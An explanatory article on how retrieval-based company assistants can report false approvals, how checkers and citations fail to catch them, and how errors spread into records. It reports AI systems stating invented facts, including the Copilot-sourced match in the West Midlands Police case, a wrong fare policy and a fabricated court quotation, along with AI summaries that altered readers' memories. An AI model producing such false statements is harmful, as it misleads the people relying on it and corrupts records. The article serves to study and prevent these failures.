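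A company can test whether a citation is faithful by changing the approver's name in a copy of the cited message and asking the question again. If the assistant still gives the old name and cites the same message, that message probably wasn't the source of its answer.

The number of citations is also a poor guide to whether the sources support an answer. In one of Wallat and colleagues' examples, the question is how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer cites documents for the words "novel" and "the choice", but none for "three months", the only part that answers the question. A checker should therefore require a citation for the sentence that names the approver.

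Exact quotations are easier to verify. The assistant copies the words that record the approval, and ordinary software checks that they appear in the cited passage. This prevents the assistant from inventing a quotation, so in the discount example it could not quote the vice-president agreeing. But it might quote "please approve 12%" from the request, which would pass the check even though it doesn't show that anyone approved the discount.

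A short reply such as "fine by me, until June" also needs context, so the software should take the sender, date and preceding message from the chat system and display them with the quotation. The employee can then see who agreed to what without relying on the model's paraphrase.

### Why most flags may be false alarms

False approvals may be rare among an assistant's answers, in which case most of a checker's flags could be wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers contain a false approval, and a checker catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of sound answers. It catches 16 false approvals, misses 4 and flags 49 of the 980 sound answers. Only 16 of its 65 flags, or about 25%, are right.

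More generally, if a share π of answers is faulty, the checker catches a share d of those and flags a share f of sound answers, then

share of flags that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The check is still useful in this example, because the share of false approvals among the unflagged answers falls from 2% to about 0.4%. But reviewers will find nothing wrong with three out of four flagged answers.

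Measured false-alarm rates are often higher than 5%. Mulakkayala and colleagues' detector caught 78.5% of RAGTruth's faulty answers and flagged 176 of the 1,757 sound ones, or 10%. About 81% of its flags were right, largely because 35% of the answers were faulty. The table applies the detector's rates, and those of the Claude judge on TRIVIA+, to 1,000 answers that include 20 false approvals.

| Checker | Caught | Missed | Sound answers flagged | Flags that are right |
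|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rates | 16 | 4 | 49 | 25% |
| Mulakkayala and colleagues' detector | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge | 16 | 4 | About 280 | About 5% |

These figures are only illustrations, because the detectors' measured rates cover all kinds of unsupported statement and may be different for approvals.

A company can reduce false alarms by checking only the answers that claim an approval. If 200 of the 1,000 answers claim one, a 5% false-alarm rate produces 9 false alarms instead of 49, and 16 of the 25 flags are correct. These answers are also easier to identify than approval questions, because a draft that names an approver usually states the approval explicitly, even if the employee only asked "Can I tell the customer it's a yes?"

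### What the retrieved passages can't show

A checker that is given only the retrieved passages can't detect that a missing passage reverses them. Suppose the vice-president writes "Approved" in the morning and "Please hold this, finance has said no" in the afternoon. If the search returns only the first message, the answer "The vice-president approved it" will pass every check on person, act, object and date. Vukovic and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss errors when source documents are incomplete. *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) recommends using its detector to flag claims for human review, but not to certify an answer as true.

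A checker may also mistake a draft for a decision. A draft contract might already contain the line "12% discount, approved by the sales vice-president" because its writer expected the approval to follow. If an answer says that the vice-president approved the discount, the text supports it word for word. To reject the answer, the checker needs information showing that the contract is an unsigned draft, which may be recorded only in the file name or the contract system.

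A claim check also misses omissions, because it only tests what the answer contains. Suppose the search finds the whole chat thread and the assistant writes "The finance director approved the 12% discount". The thread supports that statement, but the salesperson doesn't learn that the approval ends in June. For approvals, the system should therefore also check that the answer includes any conditions and end dates found in the evidence.

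The same problem affects abstentions. In one of Vukovic and colleagues' examples, an answer stated that the passages didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The passages did give a typical range of $100 to $300 per square foot, so the checker correctly flagged the answer. But if the search had missed the passage with that range, the checker would have had no basis for flagging the answer.

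A second search can recover some of the missing evidence. Before accepting an approval, the system can search later messages about the same discount for words such as "withdrawn", "on hold" and "replaced", as well as for evidence that supports the approval. This search can also miss the relevant message.

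## What happens when people rely on a false record

If a false approval passes every check, an employee may quote it to a customer, copy it into a ticket or use it to blame a colleague. Companies seldom publish such failures because the evidence is in private documents and a company that finds the mistake has little reason to announce it. The closest public cases come from an airline, a software company, a police force and a consultancy. None clearly involved a search over private documents, but they show what people do with a false statement.

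### Four public cases

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot said Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Air Canada's policy didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02.

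Air Canada never told the tribunal how its chatbot worked, though news reports often call the chatbot's answer a hallucination. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the answer may have come from a badly written script. The case didn't depend on private documents, because the correct policy was on a public web page.

In April 2025, the AI support bot for the code editor Cursor told a customer that each subscription covered only one device. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell replied on Reddit that the company had no such policy. It isn't publicly known which documents the bot searched, if any.

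The West Midlands Police case is better documented. In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham decided that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa. After public criticism, the group's chair asked the police to put their evidence in writing. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), by the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, compared the police report with Dutch records and interviews. Most of the errors it found concerned disorder around an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam.

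| Police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's last match in Britain was against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | No such match took place |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | They deployed 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 for a match in Paris |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several officers were injured | One officer lost some hearing |

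An interviewee told Cooke's inspectors that the West Ham match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, adds that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot, but it doesn't separate these from the human errors. The chief constable at the time called the figure of 5,000 officers a "professional assumption". Neither investigation mentions Copilot searching the force's own files.

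The group decided on the ban eight days before it received the report with the invented match, so the match didn't cause the ban. But the chair intended to use the report to reconsider the ban. According to the committee, a police letter sent six days before the decision already contained some claims from an AI search. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (2026) wrote to the committee in August about its investigation of the officers, staff and former chief constable.

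The fourth case is a false attribution to a judge. In July 2025, the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report on Australia's welfare system that quoted a "Justice Davis" on the evidence officials need before claiming a debt. According to Accounting Times, the judge's name is Davies, and the report cited two paragraphs of the orders in the case, one of which, paragraph 25, does not exist. Newsday (2025) reported that Deloitte would refund part of its A$440,000 fee.

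In a letter to Australia's finance department, Deloitte (2025) said its staff had used AI tools to shorten a prepared summary of the court case and to complete the report's citations. Staff gave the tools the text directly, so neither task depended on a document search. The letter doesn't mention the quotation, though the shortened summary is a plausible origin. The prompt for the citations included the complete source list, but the tools still got some citations wrong.

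### How an error becomes evidence

Employees copy an assistant's answers into places that the assistant later searches. Suppose the salesperson adds a note to the customer's sales record: "12% discount approved by the sales vice-president, 3 March." Once the system has indexed the note, a colleague asks who approved the customer's discount. The false note will probably rank above the finance director's real approval, "fine by me, until June", because the note shares several words with the question and the real approval shares none.

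The assistant now has a passage that answers the question, so the context is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. A claim check finds support for the person, the act and the date, and the citation is correct. Although the assistant invented its first answer, its second accurately repeats a company document.

Even occasional copying can start this process if many people ask. Suppose the assistant names the wrong approver in 20% of its answers about the discount, and employees save one answer in ten. Each question then has a 2% chance of creating a false record. If 20 people ask, the chance of at least one false record is

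1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰ ≈ 33%

If software saves every answer automatically, for example in a ticket, the chance rises to about 99%. These figures assume that the answers are independent. If the assistant instead gave everyone the same answer, with a 20% chance that it was false, the figures would be about 18% and 20%. In that case, though, a wrong answer saved automatically would leave 20 false records, which could fill the top ten search results and look like confirmation from several sources.

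In the West Midlands case, people repeated the errors in later documents and statements. Cooke found that inaccurate statements in the police's letter of 10 October reappeared in the report two weeks later. One officer told the inspectors that the force had based its main media messages on that report. Senior officers also gave the safety advisory group and Parliament false information that Copilot had produced.

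As the claims spread, the police lost track of where they had come from. The chief constable first told the committee that the West Ham match came from "social media scraping", then that it came from a Google search. A week after the second hearing, he wrote that it came from Copilot. The committee concluded that he hadn't misled it intentionally, because colleagues who knew about Copilot hadn't told him. If the report had recorded the tool and the source next to the claim, he could have looked them up.

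An assistant that keeps its own memory can also repeat an error without anyone copying it. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), a study of false memories in AI agents, gives one example from a maths test. An agent's stored notes linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a total. When a new problem asked only for the total, the agent identified 61 as the right answer but followed its notes and answered 122.

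The simplest protection is to keep the assistant's answers out of its own index. That doesn't help when an employee pastes an answer into an ordinary email, and a company may not want to exclude AI meeting notes if they are the only record of a meeting. For approvals, a company can have the assistant name an approver only when it has traced the approval to a message from that person or an entry in the system of record. If the assistant finds only a note reporting the approval, it would keep searching.

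When someone discovers a false record, the company also has to find the copies, because deleting one ticket leaves the minutes and emails that repeat it. If a copy has to stay, Ahmed and colleagues' tests with outdated documents suggest putting an explicit correction next to it instead of relying on a newer document elsewhere.

### What human reviewers miss

Many companies rely on employees to notice mistakes before they spread. Deloitte's staff had training in responsible AI use, including the importance of checking outputs against the source materials. They corrected some of the errors in their review but missed others.

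Readers often don't open the sources. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites evidence that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links that follow. It also describes an experiment by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries led readers to see polarised social media discussions as balanced. An employee who reads only a summary of a chat thread could miss how strongly finance objected to a discount. These studies involved the public web, and an employee about to make a costly promise may check more carefully.

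Summaries can also affect decisions. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports an experiment in which people said they would buy a product 83.7% of the time after reading a positive AI summary of its reviews, compared with 52.3% after reading the original reviews. The researchers attributed the difference to changes in framing, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people believe invented facts.

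A false summary can even affect people who saw the original event. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, showed participants a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later gave them an accurate or misleading summary of it. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the animated video showed either a stop sign or a yield sign, and the misleading summaries named the wrong one. Participants read a summary 24 to 48 hours after watching the video, then took a memory test with two choices per question.

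The analysis included 328 people. Those who had read an accurate summary identified the sign correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who had read a misleading one. Participants still remembered other details well, and 96.6% correctly answered whether the scene took place by day or at night.

The 39-point gap is between misleading and accurate summaries, so part of it may come from accurate summaries reminding people of the right sign. It is also uncertain how many people came to believe they had seen the wrong sign. If the two groups were about equal in size, 44.8% isn't clearly different from the 50% that guessing would produce. Some participants may instead have become unsure of what they had seen.

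The researchers inserted the error into the AI summaries themselves, so the memory test doesn't show how often an assistant's own errors would mislead people. In a separate test of AI errors, they asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to summarise the videos, and 19 of the 20 summaries failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. The sample was small and the task used video, so this result is weak evidence of error rates for company documents.

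Labeling a summary as AI-generated may not protect readers. *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險*, published by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026), reports that the effect on memory was no smaller when participants knew that AI had produced the summary, and that their trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference. Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* describes earlier experiments in which people who received misleading AI summaries or chats also remembered less of the true information and felt less confident about what they did remember.

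This matters for company records because the people at a meeting are often the best check on its minutes. If they read AI-written minutes that report a tentative idea as a decision, they may start to remember a decision. This research didn't test memories of real meetings, and people may remember their own commitments better than a road sign in a short animation. Asking attendees what they remember before showing them the minutes is still safer.

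### Asking the person named

In both of the larger cases, people with direct knowledge helped expose the errors. The Dutch police disputed claims about their own operation. Chris Rudge, the Sydney University researcher who raised the alarm about Deloitte's report, told Accounting Times that the titles were obviously fake to someone who knew the supposed authors' work. For a false approval, that person is usually the named approver. The sales vice-president could tell the salesperson within a minute that they had not approved anything.

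A company can't ask about every answer, so the check should depend on what the employee plans to do with it.

| Planned use | Suitable check |
|---|---|
| Finding a document to read | Open the document |
| Writing an internal note | Read the original message and link to it |
| Promising a discount, paying an invoice or changing a contract | Find the entry in the approval log, or ask the named approver |
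| Criticising or disciplining an employee | Read the original records and ask for the employee's account |

A rough calculation helps with the third row. Let p be the chance that the approval is false, d the chance that asking would reveal this, L the loss if someone acts on it and c the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile if

p · d · L > c

In the earlier example of a claim checker, 4 of the 175 approval answers it passed were false, so p is about 2.3%. Suppose asking reveals 90% of false approvals and costs €10 in staff time. On a €50,000 order, a 12% discount is worth €6,000, and asking saves about €123 on average. On a €2,000 order, it saves about €5, less than the €10 cost. The calculation leaves out damaged trust and legal costs, which would justify asking more often.

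The wording of the request matters too. "Please confirm that you approved 12% on 3 March" gives a busy manager a ready-made answer and, judging by Sim and colleagues' results, may also create a false memory. A better question is "Did you approve a discount for this customer? If so, how much, and until when?" The manager should answer before seeing the assistant's version, then compare the answer with any original message.

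If the manager replies "I don't remember, but 12% is fine", that is a new approval. The company should record it with the date of the reply, because backdating it to 3 March would create another false record. If the vice-president says no, the salesperson still doesn't know whether anyone else approved the discount, and should ask finance. If the approver has left the company or doesn't reply, the approval stays unconfirmed.

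The confirmation also has to come before the decision. In the committee's view, the safety advisory group accepted the police's recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for further justification afterwards. The police then supplied a longer and less accurate case. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, had influenced the police's assessments. A salesperson who has already promised the discount has a similar reason to accept any message that seems to support it.

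### Correcting false statements about employees

An answer about who approved something is also a statement about a person. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. "The sales vice-president approved the discount" is personal data even though it is false and gives no name, because colleagues can tell who the vice-president is.

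Article 5 of the GDPR requires the company to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Which steps are reasonable depends on how the company uses the data. An assistant that helps people find old presentations requires less care than one whose answers managers use in performance reviews.

A notice that AI can make mistakes isn't enough to meet this duty. In 2024, a task force of European data protection regulators found that such warnings help people interpret ChatGPT's output but don't satisfy the accuracy requirement. The task force was discussing a public chatbot, but the same requirement applies to a company's own assistant.

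If the vice-president discovers the false approval, the GDPR gives them several rights:

- Under Article 16, they can have inaccurate data corrected. The company normally has one month to respond.
- Under Article 18, they can ask the company to restrict its use of the data while it checks a disputed statement.
- Under Article 19, the company must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

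The last duty is hard to meet if the company doesn't know where the answer went. A log of each answer, its source passages and who read it would help, but the log would contain personal data and need its own access limits. If the company keeps the false answer for an investigation, it should mark it clearly as wrong and keep it out of the search index.

Even after every stored copy is corrected, the assistant may repeat the false statement because it can make the same wrong link between the same documents. The lasting correction is to enter the real approval in the log and direct approval questions there.

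Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. This rule could apply if a company automatically suspended the vice-president's approval rights because of the assistant's answer. It might still apply if a manager clicked "confirm", because the human involvement has to be meaningful. Someone who suffers damage from a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation under Article 82.

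### Responsibility for what the assistant tells others

When a false answer reaches a customer, the company may be liable for the loss. Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required proving five things: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, the airline made the statement negligently, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that reliance caused a loss. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Moffatt had proved all five.

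Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, or to check one against the other. This reasoning weakens a defence that companies with document assistants might want to use, because links to sources help a careful reader but don't excuse a false statement in the answer.

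The decision has limited legal weight. Business Law Today notes that it didn't come from a court, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental development of existing law on automated tools. Air Canada also presented a weak case. It relied on contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy, so Rivers never decided whether suitable terms could have protected the airline. Even so, PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) treats the case as the point when companies' liability for chatbot errors became clear.

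The award compensated Moffatt for the loss and didn't turn the chatbot's answer into airline policy. Rivers set damages at C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fares as the tribunal calculated them, then added interest and fees. Two of the decision's sums are each off by C$10, so its own figures give a difference of C$670.88. An assistant asked about the case should still report the C$650.88 that Rivers ordered.

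In the discount example, the customer hears from a salesperson and may never learn that an assistant was involved. In many legal systems, an offer can bind a company if the employee who made it appeared to have the authority to do so, so the customer might be entitled to the 12% discount even if nobody had approved it. Contracts between businesses often settle this question, for example with a clause that makes price changes valid only in a signed document. Such a clause would weaken the customer's claim, but the company would still have to explain why its salesperson had promised the discount.
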